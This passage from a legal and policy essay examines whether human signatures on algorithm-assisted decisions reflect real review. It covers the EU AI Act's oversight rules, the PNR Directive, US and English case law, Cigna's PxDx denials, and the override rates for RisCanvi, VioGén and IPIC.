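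It can also be hard to tell whether a system assesses a car or its driver. The Commission treats an ordinary number plate reader as outside the police list because it identifies vehicles, but it treats a border system as high-risk if it uses plate readings and journey times to flag a named traveller. These examples are guidance, so a court could interpret Annex III differently.

Annex III doesn't mention detaining psychiatric patients. Software that predicts suicide would probably still come under the Act as a medical device that needs outside certification.

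### Two people to confirm a face

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies this by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. The two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system's logs must identify them.

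A second check helps less than one might expect, because some faces are difficult for everyone. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches. Eighty are poor likenesses that any careful checker rejects, and 20 are close lookalikes that a checker confirms half the time. One checker would let through ten false matches on average. Two separate checkers would let through five, rather than the one that a 10 percent error rate might suggest, because both would struggle with the same 20 faces. Halving the errors is still worthwhile, but police would need other evidence to catch the rest.

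The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Only a law can make this exception, so a police force can't exempt itself. But a false match is most likely to lead to detention in these fields, and a country could require two checks before a stadium turns someone away but only one before the police arrest them.

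Article 26 would still protect that man to some extent. When police use such a system to search recorded images for a particular suspect, they must get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. They also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

Police don't need authorisation to make an initial identification of a possible suspect, provided they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. That exception would probably have covered the search that led Detroit police to Robert Williams, because they had footage of a theft and were trying to identify the thief. The ban on relying solely on the output would still have applied, but the police also had a line-up identification, although a weak one. Detroit's settlement, which requires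 further independent evidence, would have protected him better.

### When the AI Act's rules start to apply

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union postponed them in July because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the first two dates below.

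| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as reoffending scores | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| AI in the EU's large shared databases on borders and crime, if in use before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The last date comes from Article 111, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

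Older systems are those already on the market or in use when the rules for their category start to apply. They come under the rules earlier if their design changes significantly. Whether a system counts as older depends on when the provider first sold that type and model, so a police force that in 2028 buys a copy of a program first sold in 2027 may have until August 2030 to comply.

### Reviewing every match in passenger data

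Passenger screening already has a more specific rule, in the Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016. Under the directive, airlines send booking data, such as itineraries and payment details, to a passenger information unit in each EU country. The unit's software checks passengers against police databases and criteria the unit has set in advance, to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

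Article 6(5) of the Directive requires a person to review every match individually to determine whether the authorities need to act, whereas the AI Act requires that people be able to override a system. A unit that passed on any match without this review would break the rule, even if its training and software were excellent. Article 7(6) also prohibits the authorities from taking a decision with adverse legal effects solely because of the automated processing.

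In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights organisation challenged Belgium's law implementing the Directive. The Court of Justice upheld the Directive but interpreted it narrowly, partly because the software made so many mistakes. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people the software flagged were incorrect matches.

At that rate, if the software flags 600 passengers, reviewers should clear at least 500. An override rate near zero would be a strong warning sign here, unless the software had improved greatly. The figure also shows that reviewers were willing to reject matches, but it can't show whether they rejected the right ones.

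The court held that each unit needs clear, objective criteria to help reviewers decide whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The criteria must also help them check that the automated processing did not discriminate. A reviewer can often rule out a passenger who merely shares a name with a wanted man by comparing dates of birth. It is harder to assess a passenger whom the software flagged for paying in cash and booking late, so a reviewer told only to "check the match" may simply agree with the software.

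The unit must keep records of both the automated processing and the human review, so that others can check whether each was lawful. The authorities that receive a match must take the reviewer's conclusion into account and, where appropriate, prefer it to the software's. If the reviewer clears a passenger, border police would presumably need a reason other than the original match to detain her.

If the passenger challenges a decision in court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must normally be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

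The ruling also limits the kind of software that a unit can use. The Directive requires criteria set in advance, and the court held that this excludes machine learning systems that can change their criteria or the weights given to them without human intervention or review. It added that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, she may have no effective way to challenge the result. A model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged is a harder case, because it would not change its own criteria but might be just as difficult to explain.

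A unit that uses only fixed rules written by people may fall outside the AI Act, because the European Commission does not regard a simple rules engine as AI. If an AI system derives the risk indicators and a rules engine then applies them to named travellers, the Commission treats the combination as high-risk. The Directive requires an individual review in either case.

### The problem of automation bias

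People who know about automation bias can still be affected by it. Bauer argues that Article 14(4) anticipates over-reliance but cannot prevent it, and cites a study in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance.

The problem may get worse as systems improve. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* points out that people trust an accurate system more and then become less likely to notice its failures. If a program makes one mistake in 1,000 cases and an officer handles 20 cases a day, she will encounter a mistake about once every ten working weeks, which makes it hard to stay alert for one.

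Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it places duties on the provider and the deployer rather than ordering the officer to be unbiased. These organisations control much of what makes over-reliance likely and can do the most about it. The provider can change what the officer sees and when she sees it. The deployer can reduce her caseload, or stop managers from complaining when she disagrees with the software. That is a fair reading of the Act.

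But the reply holds only if the measures are effective. Article 14 doesn't specify how many of a system's errors an overseer must catch. Bauer observes that a regulator can see whether a deployer appointed and trained someone, but that this is poor evidence of whether that person could correct the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from checklists to experiments on how well oversight works. If regulators accept checklists, a deployer could pass even if its overseers never catch a mistake.

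### What a deployer would have to show

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written before the postponement, advises deployers to have evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system, and of how staff escalate problems. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, a police force with a high-risk system would need to show that:

- its overseers have suitable training, authority and support;
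- its staff follow the provider's instructions, and any input data the force controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- someone monitors the system, reports serious incidents, and suspends its use if it presents a risk;
- the force keeps the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months;
- the EU database of high-risk systems includes the system.

For face recognition searches of recorded images, the force must also document each use in the police file and send annual reports to regulators.

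A policy that lets officers override the system is weak evidence of their authority if their workload makes overriding it impractical. A regulator could learn more from calculating the time officers have for each case than from a training certificate. For example, if two officers handle 9,000 recommendations a month, each has about 225 per working day, or about two minutes per case.

The deployer may also have to explain the AI system's role in a decision to the person affected. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to this explanation if the decision has legal effects for them. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III, subject to exceptions in other laws, and applies even if a human made the decision. It would help to fill a gap in data protection law, under which people can lose the right to learn about a program's logic when a human carefully reviews the decision.

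Six months of logs may not be enough for a coercive decision, because a prisoner could discover after eight months that a score affected his case and find that the force has deleted the log. Article 26 also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a force should presumably keep the logs for at least as long as the prisoner could challenge the decision. Even then, the automatic log may record only that an officer confirmed the recommendation. *Ligue des droits humains* suggests that a better record would include the officer's own review. For a bail decision, that could be a few lines on what she checked, what the detainee told her, and why she agreed with the software.

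## Judging whether a signature stood for a real decision, and what follows if it did not

Months after a detention, the only evidence of how an official decided may be a signed form and a log entry with the time of a click. Judges presume that officials did their duty unless there is clear evidence otherwise, and American judges rarely let anyone question an official about how they reached a decision. So someone who suspects that nobody considered their case usually has to prove it some other way.

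### The Morgan cases: a duty that is hard to enforce

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order capping what agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards. The statute required a "full hearing" first, and the order included the words "careful consideration of the entire record". The agents alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff.

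A lower court struck out the allegations, but in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agents could try to prove them. Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that if an official's own recital settled the matter, officials could get round any statutory condition "by mere assertion". The opinion is best known for the sentence "The one who decides must hear", but Hughes used "hear" loosely. Subordinates could take and sift the evidence, as long as the person making the decision considered it. An official today could presumably use an AI summary in the same way, provided they weigh the evidence and do not just adopt a conclusion.

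The agents then got to question the Secretary, Henry Wallace, who testified that he had dipped into the record from time to time to get its drift. The U.S. Supreme Court voided the order in *Morgan v. United States* (1938) because the agents had not had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's case, not because of how Wallace had read the record.

The dispute returned to the Supreme Court in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), after the Secretary had issued a replacement order. The trial court had let the agents' lawyers ask him how thoroughly he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his subordinates. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". Nobody may question a judge that way, and Frankfurter thought courts should give administrators the same respect and assume they are people of "conscience and intellectual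 discipline".

The official must consider the evidence, but the person affected generally can't question the official about whether they did. In *Overton Park* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed such questioning where there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or where officials left no explanation that a court could review. A claimant therefore needs evidence from another source before questioning the official. Software can supply some of it. If a log records that an officer never opened the file, a court can use it as evidence of what the officer did without questioning the officer.

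English law gives a detained person more help. In a claim for false imprisonment, the claimant only has to prove the detention, and the defendant must then justify it. In judicial review, public bodies must explain frankly how they reached a decision, although judges seldom allow cross-examination.

### Accardi: whose judgment was it?

Joseph Accardi was born in Italy and entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without a visa. He accepted that the government could deport him but asked it not to do so yet, by suspending his deportation. The statute gave the Attorney General discretion to grant that request, and his regulations delegated the decision to the Board of Immigration Appeals. According to Accardi, while the case was pending, the Attorney General circulated a confidential list of 100 "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, and Accardi's name was on it. The Board then refused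 the request.

In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Accardi could try to prove this. The Court explained that discretion means its holder must decide "according to his own understanding and conscience". It stressed that it was reviewing only whether the Board had used its discretion, not how. If Accardi proved his allegation, he would get a new hearing without the list, though he might still lose.

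The distinction is useful to anyone challenging a decision that follows a machine's recommendation. A court may defer to the official's judgment when the challenger argues that the official weighed the facts badly, but it has no judgment to defer to if the official did not weigh them at all.

Accardi failed to prove that the Board's members had not decided freely. At the hearing, they testified that they had. Only one definitely knew that the deportation programme covered Accardi, and another could not say whether he had known. An appeals court thought the Attorney General's statements must have influenced them unconsciously, but in *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955) a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that "speculation on the effect of subconscious psychological pressures" did not justify overturning the trial judge's finding.

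This makes it harder to win a claim based on automation bias, which is a similar subconscious pressure. A doctor who explained away the one entry that contradicted a risk score may sincerely testify that the score made no difference, and a court following the 1955 ruling could simply believe her.

Justice Black dissented, joined by Frankfurter. He objected that the trial court had probed the Board members' minds, which *Morgan* discouraged, and had then relied almost entirely on their answers. He would have looked at the members' circumstances instead. The Attorney General could dismiss any of them at will, and his department had heavily publicised the programme. Black's approach seems better suited to sign-offs, because the conditions in which someone works are easier to establish than what they were thinking.

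### Time: 1.2 seconds per claim

A dispute about the American insurer Cigna has produced unusually specific evidence of how quickly an insurer's doctors signed denials, although a private insurer's refusal to pay a bill is not a detention. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses Cigna accepts for it. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that the system flagged mismatches and that the company's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

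One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. The medical director who signed the denial letter had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

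Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happened after patients had received care.

The 300,000 denials took an average of 1.2 seconds each, or 100 hours in total. If a proper review takes at least a minute, at most 2 percent of these claims can have received one, however the doctors divided their time. An average of two minutes would be much harder to interpret, because a doctor might have spent four minutes on half of the cases and none on the rest.

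Timing is also stronger evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. A screen can stay open for 20 minutes while the doctor is at lunch. A short viewing time can also mislead, if the doctor read a paper file or examined the patient before logging in. Someone relying on a log should therefore find out what else the signatory did.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna: pushing the button

Patients sued Cigna in California a few months after the report. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Under California law, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it complied with both the plans and the law because its doctors used PxDx.

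In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that Cigna's reading of the plans conflicted with their plain language. That reading would in effect let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

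A court might reason similarly about a detention form. But Drozd was only deciding whether the case could continue, so he had to treat the patients' allegations as true. Cigna (2025) has since denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The ruling also shows how hard it is to link a general practice to one person's case. Cigna produced a statement from a medical officer that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter. According to the statement, there was no such letter for three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna routinely concealed its use of the system, but had no evidence of this. The three lost the PxDx part of their claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that insurers in other lawsuits have also denied that an algorithm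 handled the plaintiffs' claims.

By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and trial was set for 30 November 2027. A prisoner or detained patient is unlikely to have lawyers who can work through that much material, so there is good reason to require public bodies to tell people when software was used in their case.

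### Text: who wrote the reasons?

Wording copied from the police file showed that the Indian magistrate who detained Jai Singh had not made a real decision. A language model can reword such a file, so reviewers have to look for other signs. Reasons that mention a brother the patient does not have, or ignore the one objection the patient raised, suggest that nobody who knew the patient read them.

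Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 524 has required police forces to preserve evidence of how an AI-assisted report was produced. According to AW Attorneys' *SB 524*, the law covers state and local police reports when AI drafts the narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, also titled *SB 524*, states that the report must name the AI program and disclose that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to verify that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

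Prosecutors and judges rely on police reports when they make coercive decisions, though a report is not itself such a decision. *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from Senator Jesse Arreguín's office, quotes the senator behind the law as arguing that a report can influence "whether or not the state takes away someone's freedom".

The signature alone is weak evidence of a real decision, because an officer can sign a report without reading it. The retained draft is better evidence. LegiPlex describes a duty to keep the first draft for as long as the final report, while the law firm LCW reads the duty as covering every draft. The software must also record who used it, who edited the text and which footage it drew on. If the draft says that a man "lunged" at an officer and the officer changed this to "stumbled", the officer evidently read that sentence and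 remembered the event. If the officer changed nothing, the draft may have been right or the officer may not have read it, and a lawyer would have to compare the report with the video.

Judge Sara Ellis made that comparison in Chicago in November 2025, in a lawsuit about federal agents' use of force during an immigration crackdown. In a two-sentence footnote to a 223-page opinion, she described body camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report. Fox 32 Chicago's *Judge's 200-page report reveals new details on federal immigration crackdown in Chicago* reports that the agent gave ChatGPT only a "brief sentence about an encounter and several images". According to Fortune (2025), Ellis thought this undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

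The inaccuracies were serious. Agents reported that a cyclist threw a bike at them. According to ABC 7 Chicago's *Federal agents engaged in widespread misrepresentations to justify use of force*, Ellis found that the video showed agents throwing tear gas first, then taking a protester's bike and throwing it. She did not find that ChatGPT had written that report, and people can write false reports without help. Her remark about ChatGPT was tentative, and the case did not depend on it. Still, a model given one sentence and a few pictures has to either leave out any further details or invent them. An officer who signs the result is vouching for details that may not come from anyone's memory.

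SB 524 would not have applied, because these were federal agents.

### Pattern: a reviewer who never disagrees

A long record of officials agreeing with a system's recommendations can show that they are not deciding case by case, even when no single file does. A judge inferred this about New York immigration officers because they detained nearly everyone. Such evidence also avoids the obstacle in *Morgan*, because nobody has to ask the officers what they were thinking.

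An unbroken run of approvals is stronger evidence of careless review when the software is wrong more often. Suppose an officer has approved 400 recommendations in a row, and a careful officer would catch half of the software's errors. If the software errs in 5 percent of cases, the chance that a careful officer would approve all 400 is about 1 in 25,000. If it errs in only 0.1 percent of cases, the chance is about 82 percent, so the run is almost no evidence of carelessness.

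A claimant therefore needs an estimate of the error rate that does not come from the officer. Independent experts could provide one by deciding a random sample of the cases again without seeing the recommendations. Even then, the pattern only makes it likely that the officer did not consider a particular case. A court may think that is enough to order fresh decisions for everyone, but not enough to compensate one person.

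### The Canadian approach: judging the reasons

Canadian judges have taken a different approach to Chinook, a spreadsheet tool the immigration department has used since 2018. It gathers details from visa applications so an officer can view many applications together, and it can generate refusal notes from standard phrases. The department says Chinook does not make decisions.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian man challenged an officer's refusal to give him a work permit to start an elevator and escalator business. He argued that the decision was unfair because the officer had used Chinook, which he described as artificial intelligence. Justice Brown of the Federal Court accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision. He said the court had to decide whether the refusal was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was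 used", and that a different approach would "elevate process over substance". He dismissed the case. Other judges of the same court have also declined to treat the use of Chinook as unfair in itself.

This approach can help an applicant because it doesn't require the logs, the source code or an officer's admission. If the reasons are generic or ignore important evidence, the court can set the refusal aside even if the officer spent an hour on it. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that reasons must reflect what is at stake for the person, so an official would have to explain a detention more fully than a visa refusal.

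But the test assumes that reasons come from the person who decided. If software can write reasons that would satisfy a judge, an official could approve every recommendation and never lose a case. Brown also found that an officer had decided, which is the point in doubt when the officer may only have clicked. A court may reasonably accept that risk for a visa, where the applicant can usually apply again. The test is a poor one where a statute allows detention only if a named person has reached a view, because good grounds cannot replace a decision that the person never made, as in *R v Adams*. A patient who receives the written reasons required by *Wooder* should likewise be able to ask whether they were the second-opinion doctor's actual reasons.

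### Unlawful detention, and damages of £1

If nobody with the power to detain made a decision, the detention is normally unlawful. In England the detained person can ask a court for release and sue for false imprisonment. Release may be brief, because the authority can often make a new, proper decision to detain, and compensation may be very small.

In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered the cases of two foreign nationals whom the Home Office had detained after they finished their prison sentences. The Home Office's published policy favoured release, but between 2006 and 2008 officials followed a secret policy of detaining almost everyone in that position. The justices held by six to three that this was false imprisonment, even though officials could lawfully have detained both men under the published policy. Lord Dyson explained that a mistake makes detention unlawful only if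 it bears on the decision to detain. Approving a detention without considering it surely meets that test.

Yet each man received only £1. A majority reasoned that the men had lost nothing, because the Home Office would have detained them anyway if it had followed the law. Three justices would have awarded a modest sum to mark the wrong.

Later courts have applied the same reasoning to the police and hospitals. In *Parker* (2018), the detective who knew the evidence against a suspect was stuck in traffic, so an inadequately briefed officer made the arrest. That officer lacked the necessary grounds, but the Court of Appeal awarded only nominal damages because the detective would have arrested the man lawfully. In *Bostridge* (2015), a man spent 442 days in a psychiatric hospital without legal authority because of an invalid community treatment order. He too received nominal damages, because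 he was ill enough that the hospital would have detained him lawfully if anyone had noticed the mistake.

These awards follow the reasonable principle that damages compensate for loss, but they also mean that a hospital pays little for empty signatures. If its doctors rubber-stamp 100 detentions and careful doctors would have ordered 95 of them, the hospital faces substantial damages for five at most, and only if those five patients find out and sue.

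To show that detention was inevitable, the hospital will naturally point to the software's high risk score for the patient. That assumes a careful doctor would have followed the score, but the purpose of requiring a doctor was to find out whether one would. Better evidence would be a fresh assessment, based on what was known at the time, by a doctor who has not seen the score.

### Detention papers that look valid

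The Mental Health Act 1983 protects people who act on someone else's signature. Under section 6(3), a hospital may rely on an application that "appears to be duly made" and to have the necessary medical recommendations, without checking whether the facts and opinions in it are true. Without that rule, staff might have to investigate the doctors before admitting someone in crisis.

The protection in section 6(3) does not make an invalid application valid. In *Re S-C* (1996), a social worker knew that the patient's father, who was the nearest relative, objected to the detention. His objection should have stopped the application, but the social worker named the mother as nearest relative instead. The Court of Appeal held that the hospital could rely on section 6(3), but that the patient could still challenge his detention. A patient should also be able to challenge detention if a doctor signed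 a recommendation without examining them, even if the form appears to be in order.

Section 15 lets whoever signed an application or recommendation correct it within 14 days of admission, with the hospital's consent. They can fix a misspelt name or an incomplete address this way, but they can't make up for an examination that never took place, because that is not a mistake in the form.

Section 139 protects staff from liability for what they do under the Act unless they acted in bad faith or without reasonable care. Anyone bringing a civil claim against them also needs the High Court's permission. NHS trusts do not have this protection, so patients usually sue the trust. A doctor who signed from a summary without seeing the patient would struggle to show reasonable care, but one who examined the patient thoroughly, then gave some weight to a faulty score that the hospital had presented as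 validated, would have a much better chance.

These protections can leave a patient with nobody to sue. In *TTM v Hackney* (2011), a mental health professional honestly but wrongly believed that a patient's brother had dropped his objection to detention. Section 6(3) protected the hospital, and section 139 would have blocked a claim over the professional's honest mistake. The Court of Appeal interpreted section 139 more narrowly, because the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees compensation for unlawful detention. The local authority responsible for the professional had to compensate the patient.

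A hospital that supplies the software may find it harder to rely on section 6(3). Its managers can hardly claim that a recommendation appeared sound if their own system showed them that the doctor signed the draft four seconds after opening it. No court appears to have decided this point, and the managers might reply that the doctor had examined the patient beforehand.

### Professional discipline

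A regulator can act against a doctor who falsely certifies an examination, even if the patient would have been detained anyway. The General Medical Council expects doctors to make sure that documents they sign are not false or misleading, and to take reasonable steps to check them. Under section 126 of the Mental Health Act, wilfully making a false statement in a recommendation is also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. A careless signature would probably not be wilful, but signing "I examined this patient" with no memory of having met her might be.

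Lawyers have already faced consequences for signing AI-assisted work. In *Ayinde* (2025), the Divisional Court in London considered two cases in which lawyers had cited authorities that did not exist. In one, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited were fictitious. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators. Trusting the client's research did not excuse the solicitor, because checking it was his job and would have been easy.

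A risk score is usually harder to check than a case citation. Anyone can look up a case in a law library, but a doctor on a ward has no similar way to discover that a model underestimates risk in older women. Discipline is fair when the signatory failed to make a check that they could have made.

### Elish: the signatory as crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues more generally that the human operator of a highly automated system can end up absorbing the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator light showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close. The valve was stuck open, and much of the early blame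 went to the operators. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and a confused crew suddenly had to fly the plane.

Clinicians who sign AI recommendations risk the same treatment as those operators and the captain of the USS *John McCain*. Requiring a human signature could therefore protect the hospital and its supplier without making the patient safer.

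The argument is less persuasive about financial liability, because in most of the English cases above the claim was against a public body, and section 139 gives individual staff some protection. Elish's concern is justified for discipline, prosecution and the loss of a career, where the signatory is more exposed. A regulator that looks only for mistakes by the doctor will probably find one.

Bad system design does not by itself excuse a signatory. The operators at Three Mile Island did not know that the valve was open, but if ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's doctors knew that they weren't opening the files. The company knew too, since the doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled, and it had designed the process to work that way. The company should therefore share the blame, but a doctor who signs 60,000 denials in a month cannot plausibly say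 that the system misled her into thinking she was reviewing them.

What a person controlled is therefore a better guide to their responsibility than whether they signed the form. A doctor should answer for claiming to have done an examination or review she did not do, and the hospital and its supplier should answer for a misleading score she could not check. Responsibility for an excessive workload is harder to divide. If she has two minutes per case and needs ten, she can refuse to sign, but then patients wait and she may lose her job. A written complaint to her managers would at least show that they knew about the problem, and a regulator should count it in her favour if she later misses something. The complaint would not make her next signature valid, because the patient is still entitled to a decision by someone who has considered the case.

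## How often human reviewers correct the AI

Laws that require a human signature are usually based on the assumption that the signer will catch at least some of the software's mistakes. The two main ways to check this are field records and experiments. Field records show how often officials depart from a tool's advice in their daily work, but rarely whether the official or the tool was right. In experiments, researchers know which advice is wrong, but the cases are usually invented and participants' mistakes can't send anyone to prison.

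### RisCanvi: a tool that staff rarely change

Catalonia's prisons have used a program called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, whether a prisoner will reoffend. Staff answer up to 43 questions about the prisoner, and the program rates the risk as low, medium or high. The rating goes into the report that a judge reads when deciding on parole.

Prison staff in Catalonia can change a RisCanvi rating if they think it is wrong. Jordi Camps, head of rehabilitation in the prison service, said they did so in only 1 percent of cases (Pascual, *RisCanvi*, 2021). In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, he said that the hundred or so "validators" who approve the ratings agree with the program "in 95% of cases, if not more". Both figures are one official's estimates. The Catalan government later commissioned an audit, Dribia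 Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), whose summary gives detailed error rates but does not report how often staff change ratings.

A 1 percent override rate is not reassuring when the program is often wrong. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, checked its ratings for 1,881 people who left prison in 2019. Within five years, 29 percent of them had committed a new crime and gone back to prison for it. The program failed to flag 84 percent of those who went back and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. Its overall accuracy was 71.5 percent, while predicting that nobody would return would have been 71 percent accurate.

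The program missed about 460 of the 545 people who went back to prison. If staff changed 1 percent of these 1,881 ratings, they changed about 19. Even if every change had corrected a missed reoffender, more than 440 would have remained.

Some of these misses result from a policy choice. Dribia Data Research explains that the prison service set the cut-offs to keep false alarms low, which inevitably means missing many people who reoffend. Camps said one of the original aims was to identify low-risk prisoners who were staying in prison unnecessarily. A validator who knows this may be right to leave a doubtful "low" rating unchanged.

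Carlos Castillo, who has studied the program for years, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. He also told Pascual that people who had only the answers to the 43 questions predicted reoffending about as well as the program did. A validator might therefore study a file carefully and still agree with a wrong rating, because the file contains the same facts that misled the program. So a low override rate doesn't necessarily mean that the program is accurate or that the reviewer has stopped looking, since both may be making the same mistakes.

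It can also be hard to say what counts as a correction. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative models that were about equally accurate. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70 percent of the prisoners. When a validator changes the rating of one of the remaining prisoners, they may just be replacing one defensible prediction with another.

An override does not always help the prisoner. Singh and Castillo cite press reports that staff lowered several high ratings and gave their reasons, but prosecutors then quoted the original ratings to oppose release. In the official record, these cases would still count as successful human oversight. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, also found that prosecutors tend to give great weight to medium and high ratings, although the program is much worse at identifying high-risk prisoners than low-risk ones.

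Sometimes reviewers have no current rating to override. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, 79 percent had no valid risk assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025).

### VioGén: officers can only raise the score

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police ask her questions and enter the answers into a program called VioGén. The program scores the risk from negligible to extreme, and the score largely determines how much protection she gets. Judges can also consider the score when deciding on a restraining order, so it can affect the liberty of the man she has accused.

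Spanish police accept the VioGén system's risk score about 95 percent of the time, officials said in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study, so both sources may be reporting the same measurement. Spain has since announced a major overhaul of the system, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), so the figure is best read as describing past practice.

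The 5 percent figure also measures only one kind of disagreement because, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, officers may raise a score but not lower it. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it unchanged, and the record will then show that the officer accepted it. The true rate of disagreement could therefore be well above 5 percent.

The Eticas audit, also in the AI Incident Database, adds that officers raise scores less often when they feel overworked. Eticas warns that its sample was not representative. If the finding is right, some of the officers' agreement with the program is due to a lack of time, since the program is no more accurate when they are busy.

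The New York Times found that 55 of 98 women in a judicial review of killings had scores of negligible or low risk. This is disturbing, but we can't judge from it how well the scores work without knowing how common such scores are. If 90 percent of all the women assessed scored that low, compared with 56 percent of those killed, the program did separate higher risks from lower ones, although it still underestimated the danger to most of the victims. Martínez Garay also urges caution about this criticism, because such killings are so rare that any system will struggle to predict them.

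According to the Interior Ministry's figures, 14 percent of women scored as low risk reported further harm, as did 8 percent of those scored as negligible risk. An officer who accepts every low score will therefore be wrong about roughly one in seven women scored as low risk.

VioGén's designers made the opposite choice to RisCanvi's and accepted many false alarms to miss fewer women in danger. Martínez Garay considers this reasonable for police protection, which hardly restricts the accused man, but much more questionable if a judge relies on the same score to restrict his liberty. An officer might therefore be right to accept a score of "high" that a judge would be wrong to accept.

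### IPIC: a rejection needs an explanation

The UK Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend action in immigration enforcement. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. Privacy International, a campaign group that studied documents the Home Office had disclosed, says that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

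Suppose an official handles 100 recommendations a day and needs three minutes to explain each rejection, but doesn't have to explain acceptances. Rejecting ten recommendations then adds half an hour to the day's work. Even a conscientious official may accept a few doubtful ones late in the day.

The Home Office's reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why staff can accept an IPIC recommendation without giving a reason, when acceptance may lead to enforcement action against someone. In a response quoted by the ICO, the Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action isn't appropriate. Having no targets removes one source of pressure, and an explanation for each rejection could help managers find out where the program goes wrong.

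IPIC appears to have no published override rate, so nobody outside the Home Office can tell how much the difference matters. On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses in electronic monitoring. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* challenges the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data. A ruling on that processing might not reveal how often staff reject IPIC's recommendations.

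### What organisations say about their own checks

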